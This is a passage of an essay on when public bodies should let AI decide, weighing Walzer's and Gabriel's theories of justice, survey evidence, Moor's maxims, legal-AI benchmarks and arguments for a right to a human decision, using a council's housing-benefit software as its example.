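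He gives two reasons for this. First, Rawls thought that many individually fair transactions could add up to an inequality so large that poor people would have to accept whatever terms the rich offered, and that institutions should counteract this drift. AI systems now influence it, and Gabriel cites the legal scholar Frank Pasquale's point that a credit score can make a default more likely because lenders charge more to borrowers they see as risky. Second, Rawls's principles cover practices that profoundly affect people's life chances, and a system that ends someone's food subsidy clearly does that.

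Gabriel derives four demands from this:

- The people deploying the system must give a public rationale for it, acceptable to citizens who disagree about much else. The private goals of a person or organisation are not enough. Developers and deployers also have a duty to test the system and explain its performance in nontechnical language.
- The system must respect basic liberties, including impartial treatment under the rule of law and possibly a right to privacy.
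- People of similar ability should have roughly equal prospects, whatever their race, sex or class. Removing discrimination at the moment of decision is not sufficient.
- Inequalities must work to the greatest benefit of the worst-off. Improving on the present system is not enough if a different design would help them more.

These demands apply across the whole basic structure, whereas Walzer would start by asking what each good means. School places illustrate the difference. Gabriel mentions that institutions already use algorithms to allocate them.

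A hypothetical city has ordinary primary schools and one selective science school, which has 100 places and 400 applicants. The city can buy one of two programs. The first ranks children by their predicted exam results and gives 8 places to children from the poorest quarter of families. The second compares each child with others who had similar schooling and gives 20 places to children from those families, but average results are slightly lower.

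On Walzer's approach, a computer could assign primary school places by lottery, because every child needs basic schooling and nobody has to judge the children. A place at the science school has a different meaning, perhaps the chance to develop an unusual aptitude. If residents also think teachers should be the ones to recognise aptitude, there is a case for leaving that selection to teachers. The second program would be acceptable if it detected aptitude that bad schooling had hidden. Using it to compensate children for being poor would be harder to justify, since poverty is not aptitude. Arneson makes a similar point about American universities. He takes the social meaning of their places to be meritocratic, so that meaning is an obstacle to affirmative action that he assumes would reduce income inequality.

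Gabriel's demands would favour the second program if it gave children of similar ability more equal prospects, even if most residents preferred to reward exam results. They don't require a teacher to pick the pupils. A program could do that if the city had tested it and could explain it to parents. The decision to reserve for human judgement would be the choice between the two programs, which the city would have to make in public and for public reasons. A head teacher's wish to raise the school's ranking would not be a public reason for choosing the first program.

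Gabriel can reject an unjust meaning however popular it is, which Walzer finds hard to do. But the disagreement remains. The councillor who thinks benefits should reward work probably doubts that the worst-off should always come first, so it may be hard to find a rationale she can accept. Gabriel also expects conflicts between treating individuals consistently and producing similar outcomes for groups. His principles are too general to explain why a prize might need human judges while a school lottery does not.

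The two approaches are easier to combine than their starting points suggest. The council could use Walzer's method to find out what residents think the benefit is for, and use Gabriel's demands to rule out some of their answers. An answer that denies a group its basic liberties should not become the criterion, even if nobody in the city objects.

### What people say they would reserve

Surveys can show how people understand a particular good. The useful ones distinguish people who object to AI because it makes too many mistakes from people who think its use is wrong in itself, since improvements in AI may change the first group's minds but should not change the second's.

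Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard tried to separate these in their working paper *Performance or Principle* (2025). They surveyed 2,357 American adults about 940 occupations, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. Each participant rated a sample of occupations twice, first for AI as it was then and again for an imagined AI that outperformed humans at lower cost. The paper's abstract, reprinted in the blog post *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), adds that quotas matched the sample to census demographics and the survey produced 23,570 occupation ratings, or ten per person.

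The public supported automating 30% of the occupations with current AI and 58% with the better and cheaper version. These percentages are shares of occupations, not of Americans who favour automation, and people did not necessarily object on principle to automating the other 42%. Friis and Riley also measured moral repugnance, the feeling that using AI for a job would be wrong whatever its benefits. They describe only a small subset of occupations as sacrosanct, including clergy, childcare workers and therapists. Fraud examiners and school psychologists fall into what they call "moral friction zones", where AI is capable of the work but people find its use repugnant. The finding about fraud examiners is relevant to a council that is about to buy fraud software.

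The averages for single occupations are somewhat uncertain, because each occupation received only about 25 ratings on average (23,570 ratings across 940 occupations). Also, a respondent who cannot believe that software would ever be a better therapist may reject the imagined AI in the second round for the same practical reason as in the first. The separate repugnance scale helps with this, though respondents still use it to rate whole occupations, which combine different tasks. For example, a childcare worker comforts children and fills in attendance records, and few parents would mind a computer keeping the records.

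More specific questions are closer to the choices employers and schools face. *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025) reports a survey of a representative sample of 587 Americans covering 100 uses of AI, some described as having no human review. The researchers registered their plans before collecting the data. Participants found it less acceptable for AI to hire people without human review than to grade student work without it.

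In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) studied people's willingness to hand their own tasks to AI by surveying 289 American adults who had used it before. They wrote 45 scenarios across nine areas of life, and each participant answered questions about one scenario from each area, giving 2,601 responses. For the main question, participants rated how much of a task they would hand to an AI system that could do all of it, from 0 (none) to 4 (all).

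| | Average answer | Wanted AI to do none of it | Wanted AI to do all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | 10.4% | 21.1% |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | 18.7% | 17.0% |
| Mental health and emotional support | 1.51 | 31.8% | 10.0% |
| All nine areas | 2.06 | 16.0% | 15.0% |

Physical health averaged 1.95 and workplace tasks 1.96. Trust was the factor most strongly associated with willingness to delegate. A one-point rise in trust went with a rise of about 0.47 points in how much of the task people wanted AI to do. People who worried that automation would make life less fulfilling wanted less of it. Privacy worries varied a lot between areas but made no difference once the researchers accounted for the other factors.

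Wheeler and colleagues also asked participants who wanted at least some AI involvement how the system should do the task. About 66% of the usable answers described assistance or collaboration, 48% described the AI carrying out the task, and 26% described both. The researchers conclude that people often want "bounded autonomy", in which AI does much of the work and a person keeps control. Some participants asked for this control, for example by wanting to approve an appointment before the AI confirmed it, but only 8.8% of the answers explicitly kept review, approval or the final decision for a human. The other participants may have taken human control for granted or not cared about it.

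This sample probably viewed AI more favorably than the country as a whole does. About 62% had a positive view of it, 88% considered themselves at least moderately knowledgeable about it, and more than three quarters were under 45. The bigger problem for the council is that participants were thinking about an assistant working for them. A tenant can fire her travel agent, human or AI, but she has no say over the software her city uses to check her.

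Workers are a third group with views on what AI should do. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao and colleagues (2025) asked American workers about tasks they currently do. Even when prompted to consider job losses and reduced enjoyment, the workers favoured automation for 46.1% of the tasks. But a caseworker might be happy to stop reading bank statements that her claimants might want her to keep reading.

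### When AI itself is the objection

People's answers about AI in court may reflect their views of AI more than their views of courts, which makes all this evidence harder to use. In *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello, Michael Inzlicht and colleagues report that most participants did not oppose the AI uses they were asked about, but most of those who did said they would keep their view even if AI proved beneficial. Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes the researchers' summary of a later version, which used representative American samples and also covered 69,890 news headlines from 2018 to 2024. The headlines treated AI as a moral matter at levels comparable to, though slightly higher than, those for genetically modified food and vaccines, with the sharpest rise in the weeks after ChatGPT's launch.

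Most opponents of an AI use can still be a small share of the public. If 20 people in 100 opposed a use and 12 of them would never change their minds, those 12 would be a majority of opponents but only 12% of the public. A 2025 version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* found that most opponents disregarded risks and benefits for three of the four applications studied: AI art, AI companions and legal AI.

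The researchers also found that a single underlying factor best explained attitudes to art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions. People who objected to one tended to object to the others. A person's answer about legal AI may therefore reflect her attitude to AI more than her view of what a fair trial is, and the council should not treat it as evidence of what a particular good means.

This is compatible with the large differences that Friis and Riley found between occupations. A single factor can explain which people object more than their neighbours, even though the average level of objection differs between, say, clergy and cashiers. Comparing uses is therefore the better guide to social meanings. Residents who reject software for housing benefit and parking permits at the same rate are probably reacting to the software, but if they accept it for permits and reject it for benefits,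 the council ought to understand what is different about the benefit.

An objection can be reasonable even if it ignores consequences. Most people would refuse to sell a verdict even if the buyer could show that the sale would do more good than harm. Oldemburgo de Mello (2026), in *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?*, accepts that treating AI as morally non-negotiable could be reasonable, and asks whether it is, given what we know about AI and how people come to moralise things.

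A survey can show the council what residents think now, how many disagree, and whether better performance would change their minds, but it cannot settle whose understanding of the good should count. Repeating the survey over several years could also show whether an objection lasts once people have used the technology. But an objection can be widespread, sincere and lasting, and still be unjust. Many people in the nineteenth century thought it improper for women to practise medicine, and proof that a particular woman was an excellent doctor would not have persuaded all of them. The council still has to ask what the reason for an objection is, and whether it could give that reason to the person the objection disadvantages. Arguments from dignity are meant to provide such a reason for having humans decide.

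### Who should choose the criterion

When interpretation and surveys don't settle the criterion for a public benefit, somebody has to choose it. An elected legislature has the best claim to do so, because it answers to all citizens, including those who pay for the benefit and never receive it. It can also revise the criterion openly. But claimants may be a small and unpopular minority, and a majority can vote for a criterion that treats them badly. Gabriel's demands are most useful here as a limit on which criteria the legislature may choose.

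Professions know things about a good that legislators do not, and they may protect parts of it that no distributive criterion covers. In *Defending the Medical Sphere*, Margo Trappenburg (2025) looks back at the spread of markets into public services between the 1980s and the early 2000s. She thinks Walzer's theory helped preserve shared understandings of how to distribute goods. Medical care was still distributed according to need, but professional norms, such as the rule that doctors should not advertise, were lost. She concludes that a sphere involves more than distribution.

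This exposes a gap in the council's first step. A hospital could allocate treatment strictly by need and still lose something if its doctors started behaving like salespeople. Housing software could likewise pay the right tenants while the office's staff lost the habit of telling people about other help they could get. A list of goods and criteria would omit that habit, but an experienced caseworker might mention it.

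Professions also have their own interests. A ban on advertising protects patients from sales talk, but it also protects established doctors from competitors. When caseworkers say that only a caseworker can judge need, they may be right, but they are also defending their jobs. They should give evidence about the criterion but not have the final say over it.

Trappenburg also defends narrow roles against policymakers who increasingly want officials to put together tailor-made help for a citizen, unhindered by the boundaries between spheres. Such help may well be kind to a family with debts, illness and a threatened eviction, but she argues that considering citizens within one sphere at a time prevents agencies from abusing their power. A housing officer who also handles school attendance can hint that the rent money depends on getting the children to school.

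The people affected know what a decision does to them, which is why Amsterdam's Participation Council could object, before the city had any results, to scoring every applicant. Such a committee will not represent future claimants perfectly, and it has an interest in generous rules. A citizens' panel of residents chosen by lot, who hear evidence before they deliberate, would have less of a stake and could offer more considered views than the quick reactions that surveys record. But a few dozen residents have no mandate, and whoever picks their expert witnesses can influence their conclusions.

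For housing benefit, it would be sensible to leave the choice to the elected council, within national law, and require it to hear claimants and caseworkers first. A panel would be worth its cost if the councillors were badly split over what the benefit is for. Before asking vendors for prices, the council should publish the criterion in words a tenant can understand, with its reasons for rejecting the main alternative. Otherwise the engineers will have to choose a prediction target themselves, which would settle the councillors' disagreement about work and need in a technical specification.

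## Compare AI with people at applying the criterion

Once the council has published its criterion, it can compare how well the software and the caseworkers apply it. People already disagreed in the 1970s about how much such a comparison should matter. Joseph Weizenbaum argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that people ought not to give computers judicial decisions or psychiatric judgements. He accepted that a computer might get some of them right, "but always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

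Weizenbaum (1976), replying to McCarthy's harsh review of his book in *A Response to John McCarthy*, wrote that he saw no limit in principle to the intelligence a computer could reach. But he thought its intelligence would always be alien to some human affairs, because computers learn about the world through different experiences from people's. He also opposed psychotherapy by machine, even if it appeared to cure people. He pointed out that a prefrontal lobotomy also "cures" certain mental disorders but harms the patient. He feared that people whose therapist was a computer would come to regard themselves as objects.

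In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979), the philosopher James Moor separates the ability to make a decision from the power to make it. Many people may be able to make a president's decisions, but only the one who is elected has the power. Moor thought a computer's ability at a given task was an empirical matter, to be found out by testing. In 1979 he thought the evidence supported neither the enthusiasts, who expected machines to match the range of the human mind before long, nor the critics, who had all but ruled it out.

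Moor thought Weizenbaum confused a lack of information with a lack of competence in his argument about alien intelligence. A physician may make better medical decisions than anyone in a community she is visiting, and a computer that has never had an infection may be good at treating one. That seems right about outsiders who have the relevant information, but it does not answer the objection to machine psychotherapy. A patient could come to see herself as an object however competent the program was, so no test of accuracy can answer that objection either. The council still has to test its software, because a tenant would have an obvious reason to complain if it made more mistakes than a caseworker would.

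### Clear and fuzzy standards

Moor distinguishes two extremes of decision-making, which call for different evidence of competence. Under clear standards, every decision is either correct or incorrect, as in betting on horses. A long record of winners shows that a bettor is competent, and it hardly matters whether he can explain his choices. Under fuzzy standards, some decisions are hard to classify as correct or incorrect, so the record is weaker evidence and the justifications matter more. For example, a colleague can check a professor's reasons for individual grades but can't count how many of the grades were "correct".

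Moor's example of a computer that could justify its advice was MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on drugs for bacterial infections. It contained more than 200 rules, each linking a set of findings to a conclusion, and it could explain how it reached its advice. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75% of cases. The experts disagreed about some therapies, so MYCIN's record could never be completely clear.

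Housing benefit involves both kinds of decision. Records show whether a tenant earned more than the limit last month, so the council can score software on income by counting its errors. But whether she and her lodger form a single household may not be a matter of record, because two careful caseworkers could look at the same shared groceries and separate bank accounts and disagree. To assess the software on that question, the council would have to read its reasons, which are good evidence only if they actually produced the decision.

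MYCIN's explanations came from the rules it applied, but the link between a language model's explanation and its answer is less certain. The law professor Eric Posner warned in an April 2026 lecture that a model's plausible legal arguments may not be what produced its answer, according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* He sees a similar gap between how human judges publicly justify their decisions and how they make them, so the council should be wary of its caseworkers' written reasons as well. One check is to change a detail that the stated reason makes irrelevant, such as the lodger's name, and see whether the decision changes.

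### Moor's three dubious maxims

Moor considers three general limits on computer decisions. He finds each plausible but rejects it because of a case where breaking it would do more good.

- *Computers should never make a decision that people want to make.* Moor agrees that a computer choosing which shoe someone puts on first would be a pointless intrusion. But if computers could diagnose and treat illness so well that they saved many lives, that would outweigh people's wish to decide for themselves.
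- *Computers should never make a decision that people can make more competently.* Some factory work and long space flights are so boring or dangerous that it would be better to accept somewhat worse decisions and spare people the job.
- *Computers should never make a decision that people cannot override.* Suppose computers drove cars far more safely than people, and accidents soared whenever a passenger took over. It would then be better to prevent passengers from taking over.

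The second counterexample is the most likely to tempt a council with a backlog, but it does not transfer easily to casework. Moor's factory worker benefits from giving up the job. If a caseworker hands dull files to less accurate software, she benefits but tenants bear the extra mistakes. Speed is a better reason to accept less accurate software. Software that decides new claims in a day might meet need better than caseworkers who take three months, even if it makes slightly more errors, because a late payment also leaves someone without rent money.

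Moor recommends judging computer decisions by whether they promote people's goals and values better than human decisions would. The one thing computers should never decide is what those basic goals and values are and how they rank. His examples include promoting human life and happiness, reducing suffering and searching for truth. There is no further standard for judging these goals, so there would be no way to test a computer's decision to change them. He does not expect this prohibition to limit computers much, because people rarely change their basic goals.

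The philosopher Deborah Johnson (2025) doubts that anyone can draw this line. In *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, she argues that computers cannot be kept from choosing values in the way Moor wanted, because of the nature of values and how closely they are tied to computer decisions. The housing software supports her argument, since whoever sets its threshold decides how much a wrongful flag matters compared with an overpayment. An engineer may make that choice while adjusting a setting, or a model may absorb values from old case files, as Amsterdam's did.

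A weaker form of Moor's rule still holds. Councillors can set the threshold themselves and examine how each option affects tenants. They do not satisfy the rule if they only vote that the benefit is for people in need and treat everything after that as technical.

Moor adds that computers cause decisions without being morally or legally responsible for them, so people must keep asking for evidence that the computer is competent. He imagines a company announcing that a computer has decided to lay off 20% of the staff, when the computer has only listed the 20% with the least seniority. A council does something similar if it tells a tenant that the software found her ineligible, when the software only found that two addresses did not match.

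### AI and judges on the same cases

Some of the most direct recent comparisons come from law. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) repeated with OpenAI's GPT-4o an experiment in which 31 US federal judges had decided a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. The experiment's four versions varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. Sympathy influenced the judges, while law students who also took part behaved much like GPT-4o. Posner and Saran tried to prompt the model to decide more like a judge, but failed.

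This experiment measured what influenced the decisions, which is easier to establish than whether they were just. If sympathy means that the judges favoured likeable defendants, they used a reason that should not affect punishment. But if it means that they noticed something relevant to what the defendant deserved, GPT-4o missed part of the criterion.

The same problem arises when a tenant reports a pay rise to the council late because she was in hospital. If the rules excuse lateness for a good reason, software that ignores the hospital stay applies them wrongly. If they do not, a caseworker who makes an exception may be kind, but she may also make fewer exceptions for people she finds rude.

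Posner and Saran's follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, used a question with clearer answers. It compared GPT-5 with 61 federal judges on a case about a passenger hurt while getting a lift from a friend (Lawtee Blog, *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*). The researchers varied where the accident happened, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the governing law was a rule or a standard. A rule might apply the law of the state where the accident happened, while a standard might apply the law of the state most closely connected to the dispute. GPT-5 was correct every time. The University of Chicago Law School reports that the judges were inconsistent and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong.

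That is strong evidence that GPT-5 could apply this area of law as written. But choosing which state's law applies is a technical step, and a perfect score on it does not show that the passenger would get the compensation he was due. In a real case, lawyers for each side could also try to correct the judge. Posner himself is not persuaded by the model's consistency. He says law students apply rules rigidly too, and asks, "Would you want law students to be judges?" That is a good question, but neither experiment shows that the judges departed from the rules wisely.

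*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) reports how language models did on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, which hears disputes over public contracts. On the knowledge test, GPT-4.1 answered up to 88.4% of questions correctly when it could draw on retrieved legal texts. To test their reasoning, the models also had to write a ruling, which examiners with experience of the job marked. GPT-4.1 got the highest mark, 37 out of 100. One comment was that "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully". Another language model also marked the rulings, and its grades differed substantially from the examiners'.

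A council that saw only the first score would have thought the model was nearly ready. In Moor's terms, the knowledge test had clear standards, while the ruling, which was much closer to the board's work, had fuzzier ones. GPT-4.1 is now several generations old, so its score of 37 is weak evidence about current models, but the gap between the two scores is still a reason to test software on the whole task.

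Newer models do better at legal judgement, at least on one benchmark. *JusticeAxis* (2026) tests whether models apply a rule too rigidly or, at the other extreme, use discretion with no legal basis. It classifies each answer as closest to the reference judgement or to one of these two mistakes. It also scores four parts of each judgement separately. GPT-5.6 averaged 91% correct across the four parts and Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 79%. Both did worst on sentencing, at 85% and 68%.

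| | Closest to the reference judgement | Closest to rigid rule application | Closest to ungrounded discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 93.8% | 5.5% | 0.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.4% | 11.7% | 3.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B with legal search | 80.5% | 18.0% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 54.7% | 14.8% | 30.5% |

When the strongest models erred, they were usually too rigid, which fits what Posner and Saran found. Qwen, a smaller model, mostly erred by improvising until it could search the law. Search nearly eliminated that mistake and made rigid answers slightly more common. These scores measure agreement with reference answers, so a council cannot learn from them how its own experienced officials would have done on the same cases.

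People also disagree with each other, which limits how well they can apply any criterion as a group. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a study of how AI might supply terms that a contract leaves out, finds much more disagreement among people than among models. It also cites an earlier study in which three models' answers were about as far from the average human answer (19.7 to 24.1 percentage points) as a typical individual's were (21 to 23 points).

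Consistency has some value in itself, because two tenants with the same income and rent should get the same answer whoever opens their files. But agreement is easier to measure than correctness. Software that applies the household rule incorrectly makes the same error in every file the rule affects, while a caseworker who misunderstands the rule gets only her own files wrong, and a colleague may notice.

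### Predicting an outcome and deciding what someone is due

Even a system that predicts very well may be predicting the wrong thing. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) criticises systems that use machine learning to predict what will happen to individuals and base decisions about them on those predictions. Its standard example is COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend.

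The definition excludes programs that apply written eligibility rules and programs that imitate officials' past decisions, although people often group both with the software it covers. The council's software is therefore mostly outside the critique as long as it checks whether a tenant qualifies now. Amsterdam's model, which learned from past investigations, falls under what Wang and colleagues call automating judgement. If the council bought a model that predicted who would lose their home next year and gave out extra help based on those predictions, the critique would apply in full.

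Wang and colleagues imagine a state that drops its minimum driving age. Applicants must instead pass a driving test and a statistical evaluation of their risk of an accident in the next year. Accidents fall at first. But neighbourhood and wealth turn out to predict accidents, so the system works against poorer applicants, and some families move house to improve their scores. A teenager who has passed the driving test can still be refused a licence because other people who resemble her had accidents, and she may never learn the reason.

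How relevant a forecast is to the criterion depends on what is being allocated. Punishment should depend on what someone deserves for what she has done, so even a perfect forecast of her next crime would not show that she deserves a longer sentence now. Help to prevent homelessness should depend on need, which is partly a matter of what will happen to someone without the help. A forecast of that is relevant, but it doesn't show what the help would achieve.

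Suppose the council can give one more grant. Without it, Ann has a 60% chance of eviction and Bea has a 30% chance. The grant would reduce Bea's risk to 10%, but Ann's only to 55%, because Ann's landlord is selling the building. A model that ranks tenants by risk would rank Ann first, although the grant would reduce Bea's risk by four times as many percentage points. Some councillors might still think Ann has the stronger claim because she is in more danger, and predicting either woman's risk more accurately would not settle whether they are right.

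Past decisions can also mislead the model about who is at risk. Wang and colleagues describe an algorithm that learned that hospital patients with asthma were less likely to be readmitted. Doctors had been sending these patients to intensive care, where better treatment reduced their risk. If a charity has been paying the arrears of tenants with disabilities, a housing model could likewise learn that these tenants rarely lose their homes.

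The target is often a substitute for what the decision-maker cares about, as spending was for medical need. COMPAS is meant to assess the risk a defendant poses before trial, but it actually predicts re-arrest within two years or failure to appear in court, according to the table on Wang and colleagues' project page. Arrests depend on where the police patrol as well as on who commits crimes. Accuracy also tends to be lower than buyers expect. The health technology company Epic claimed that its tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, scored between 0.76 and 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. A later study found a score of 0.63.

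Wang and colleagues identify seven such flaws and report at least partial evidence of every one in each of eight prominent systems. Some of that evidence is their own analysis or comes from related systems, so the overall result is weaker than it looks. They conclude that systems of this kind are illegitimate by default and that developers should have to show otherwise. Developers should face a heavier burden of proof when the stakes are high, when people have no alternative provider, and when the system imposes burdens rather than offering opportunities. All three conditions hold when a council uses such a system to decide whether to take away someone's rent money.

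Shifting the burden of proof seems justified, but it does not show that caseworkers decide well. Officials also guess at the future, often from a short interview, and their guesses may be worse. Wang and colleagues cite research in which COMPAS was no more accurate than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice, a poor result for COMPAS and not a good one for human forecasting either. They accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every available alternative does serious harm. They also suggest alternatives that rely less on forecasts, whether by people or software, such as published priority categories or a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard.

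### When a capable system merits only some decisions

Comparing error rates assumes that the software has the same goals as the council. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, make delegation depend on how accurate the AI's beliefs are, how closely its values match those of the person delegating, and its reach, meaning the options and problems it can get to.

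They show how demanding it would be to delegate everything. Even if the council and the AI had identical values, the council should be willing to hand over any decision whatever only if it had what the theory calls total trust. For every quantity X and every number t:

E_council[X | E_AI(X) ≥ t] ≥ t

Here E is an expectation, the average value that someone assigns to X given their beliefs. Under the condition, whenever the council learns that the AI expects X to be at least t, the council must come to expect at least t too, whether X is a tenant's income or next year's rents. If the AI's values may differ from the council's, the council must also agree with the AI's preferences between possible actions once it knows what the AI believes and wants, which is more trust than most people would place in a colleague.

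Delegating a particular kind of decision requires less, but better information may still not be enough to justify it. In one of their examples, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely, or leave it shut and get nothing. She expects 2 on average, so she opens it. Her agent Bob would first learn one of the two values that the box doesn't contain. If he wanted exactly what Alice wants, letting him decide would raise her average to about 2.33. But Bob values whatever is in the box either 4 more or 3 less than she does, with equal probability, so he sometimes opens bad boxes and leaves good ones shut. Her average with Bob deciding is about 1.92, less than the 2 she gets by deciding herself, so she should not delegate even though he knows more.

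Reach can reverse such a result. In another example, Bob has the same beliefs and values as Alice but can open two better boxes that she cannot. Her average is about 0.67 per box and his is 1.9, so she gains by delegating even if he charges a modest fee. Housing software has this kind of reach because it can check 10,000 files overnight and find tenants the city has been underpaying. It can also mistakenly stop hundreds of payments overnight, which no caseworker could do.

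The council can therefore judge each use of the software separately. In the earlier example, the software leaves 9,350 tenants unflagged, and 9,310 of them are entitled to their payments. If it only renewed these tenants' payments, it would be right 99.6% of the time, compared with 98% for renewing everyone's payments without software. If it stopped payments for the 650 tenants it flags, it would be right about a quarter of the time. The council could reasonably let the software renew payments but not stop them.

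The theory assumes that both parties consistently maximise expected value, which Herrmann and colleagues admit is rarely true in practice, especially of neural networks. It also measures success by the delegator's own values. Here the delegator is the council, so the interests of the tenant who loses her home count only as far as the council cares about them. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that a delegator could learn by trial and error which decisions to hand over, but they think this suits low stakes better than high ones. The council could therefore try it with reminder letters, but not with evictions.

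### Testing the housing software

Before signing a contract, the council could draw 1,000 files at random and have the software and the caseworkers decide each one separately. Officials who had seen neither answer would then determine the correct one. About 980 of the tenants would be entitled, which is enough to distinguish a wrongful-flag rate of 5% from one of 2%. Only about 20 would be ineligible. If the software caught 16 of them, its true success rate could plausibly be from about 60% to 90%, so the council would need to add more files known to be ineligible. Where officials could not agree on the correct answer, they could compare the software's reasons with the caseworkers' without knowing which were which. The council would need a different test if caseworkers would be using the software's advice, because people working with AI may do better or worse than either does alone.

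If the software wrongly stops more payments than the caseworkers do, and tenants get no benefit in return, such as faster decisions, the council should not let it stop payments. The council can conclude this without a theory of human dignity. If the software makes fewer mistakes, the council has one less reason to keep the decision with a caseworker, but a tenant might still want a person to hear her, or object to the company that would control the software.

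## Ask whether people are owed a human decision

Suppose the council's test shows that the software makes fewer mistakes than the caseworkers on every kind of file. Many people would still want a person to decide. According to *The right to human decision*, political bodies that govern most of the world's population have endorsed some right to a human decision. The council needs to know what reason there could be for such a right, other than accuracy.

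### When the giver is part of the good

Honour is the clearest case of a good whose value depends on who gives it. If a novelist wins a prize from other writers and then learns that a program picked her book and none of them opened it, the prize loses most of its value for her.

Her complaint rests on a short argument:

1. People value some goods partly because particular people choose to give them.
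2. When a program selects the recipient, those people have not chosen her, even if they would have.
3. So the recipient of the program's choice does not get the good.

If the premises hold, accuracy is irrelevant, just as skill cannot help a forger produce a genuine signature.

The argument is plausible for votes. A program might predict from residents' data how each of them would vote, but a mayor it installed would have no authority from them, because none of them had voted for her. The argument is also plausible for friendship, since an invitation means little if a program drew up the guest list and the host never looked at it. A jury's verdict is a mixed case. Whether the defendant was at the scene doesn't depend on who decides the question. But a conviction also expresses the condemnation of the defendant's fellow citizens, and it is hard to see how a program could express that for them.

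The argument fails for most of what a council hands out. A tenant can still pay her rent if software approved her housing benefit. Parking permits, tax refunds, kidneys and antibiotics are also just as useful when software allocates them. Jobs and medical care are partial exceptions. A new employee gets her salary however the firm chose her, but she may also want to know that her future colleagues picked her. A patient may not care who read her scan but care very much who tells her the result.

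We can reasonably sort these goods by asking what the recipient would lose if she learned that a program had chosen her, but the answers can change. Chess players are now proud when a computer rates their move the best on the board, because they want the move to be right and don't need anyone to admire it. If writers came to feel that way about their novels, the prize jury would have less reason to read them.

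### Fifty more mistakes a year

Parole, the early release of a prisoner, is a harder case. Many people who would happily let software renew a parking permit would not let it refuse parole. The argument that the value of some things depends on who gives them does little to support a human decision here, because freedom is worth the same to a prisoner whoever grants it.

Suppose a parole panel hears 1,000 cases a year and gets 15% of them wrong, while an AI system would get 10% wrong. Suppose also that people agree on which decisions are wrong.

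| | Panel | System | Extra mistakes by the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoners wrongly refused | 90 | 60 | 30 |
| Prisoners wrongly released | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| All wrong decisions | 150 | 100 | 50 |

Reserving the decision for the panel therefore leads to 50 more wrong decisions a year. If a refused prisoner waits a year for her next hearing, the 30 extra refusals take away a total of 30 years of freedom. The 20 extra releases put other people at risk.

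Fifty is also a net figure. If the panel and the system are both wrong in the same 60 cases, the panel alone is wrong in 90 and the system alone in 40. Handing the decision to the system would harm those 40 people, who could complain that the panel would have treated them correctly. But keeping the panel would give 90 people the same kind of complaint. Anyone who wants to keep the panel should be able to explain why to a prisoner who stays in her cell because of it.

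### Someone to bear the weight

The philosopher Christine Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, thinks there is such a reason, which would remain even if human experts agreed with everything the AI decided. She starts from what Stephen Darwall called recognition respect, the respect people are entitled to just because they are human moral agents. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Everyone has a claim to recognition respect.
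2. When a decision goes to the core of someone's life, such as a life sentence or a refusal to pay for life-saving treatment, this respect requires somebody to take responsibility for endorsing it in her case, knowing what it will mean for her.
3. Only a moral agent can do this, and AI systems are not moral agents of the right kind. They have no self-consciousness and don't share human vulnerability.
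4. So a person should make the decision.

Susienka calls the responsibility in the second premise "bearing the moral weight". She thinks the claim is strongest where the parties already have a relationship that involves duties, as a judge has with a defendant or a doctor with a patient. A judge who only reads out a system's sentence has not adopted it as her own. Susienka also objects to statistical reasoning about people, writing, "I deserve a judgment about my case, not a report about people like me".

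That last complaint is weaker than it sounds. Doctors and judges also rely on what usually happens to similar people, and a language model can read a prisoner's whole file, including the letter from her daughter. The second premise is more persuasive, because it would be disturbing if nobody had to think about what it means to keep her in prison for another year.

But the conclusion doesn't quite follow. A panel member could read the system's decision and its reasons, check them against the file, decide that she agrees, and tell the prisoner so in person. She would then bear the weight of a decision that the system reached first. Susienka doubts that this would work, because reviewers feel pressure to go along with the system. She cites a warning by the legal scholar Karen Yeung that such people can become "moral crumple zones", who absorb the blame for a system they only partly control.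 That is a serious practical worry about how reviewers behave, but it does not show that respect requires the person to reach the decision first. Many human decisions would also fail the same standard, since a judge who gets through forty cases in a morning may not feel the weight of any of them.

Susienka doesn't claim that the argument could always justify 50 more mistakes. She allows that AI may sometimes be the best option all things considered, and that someone who has suffered biased treatment might prefer an AI judge and should perhaps have one. If the claim to a human decision belongs to prisoners, they can give it up. Suppose the board let prisoners choose and 300 of the 1,000 asked for the panel. At the same error rates, there would be 15 more mistakes instead of 50. Most would fall on people who had accepted the risk, but about six would be wrongful releases, which endanger people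 who had no choice.

Susienka's second argument, which draws on the American philosopher John Dewey, is that citizens who stop making serious judgements lose both the ability to make them and the sense that they are responsible for their society. A judge who has to impose a harsh sentence herself may start to ask whether the law is right, whereas software that applies the same law may not prompt anyone to ask. A prisoner can't waive this concern on everybody's behalf, but meeting it does not require a panel in every case. If the panel decided 100 randomly chosen cases a year, its members would keep their skills and continue to question the law, and there would be about five extra mistakes a year.

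### The standing of the judge

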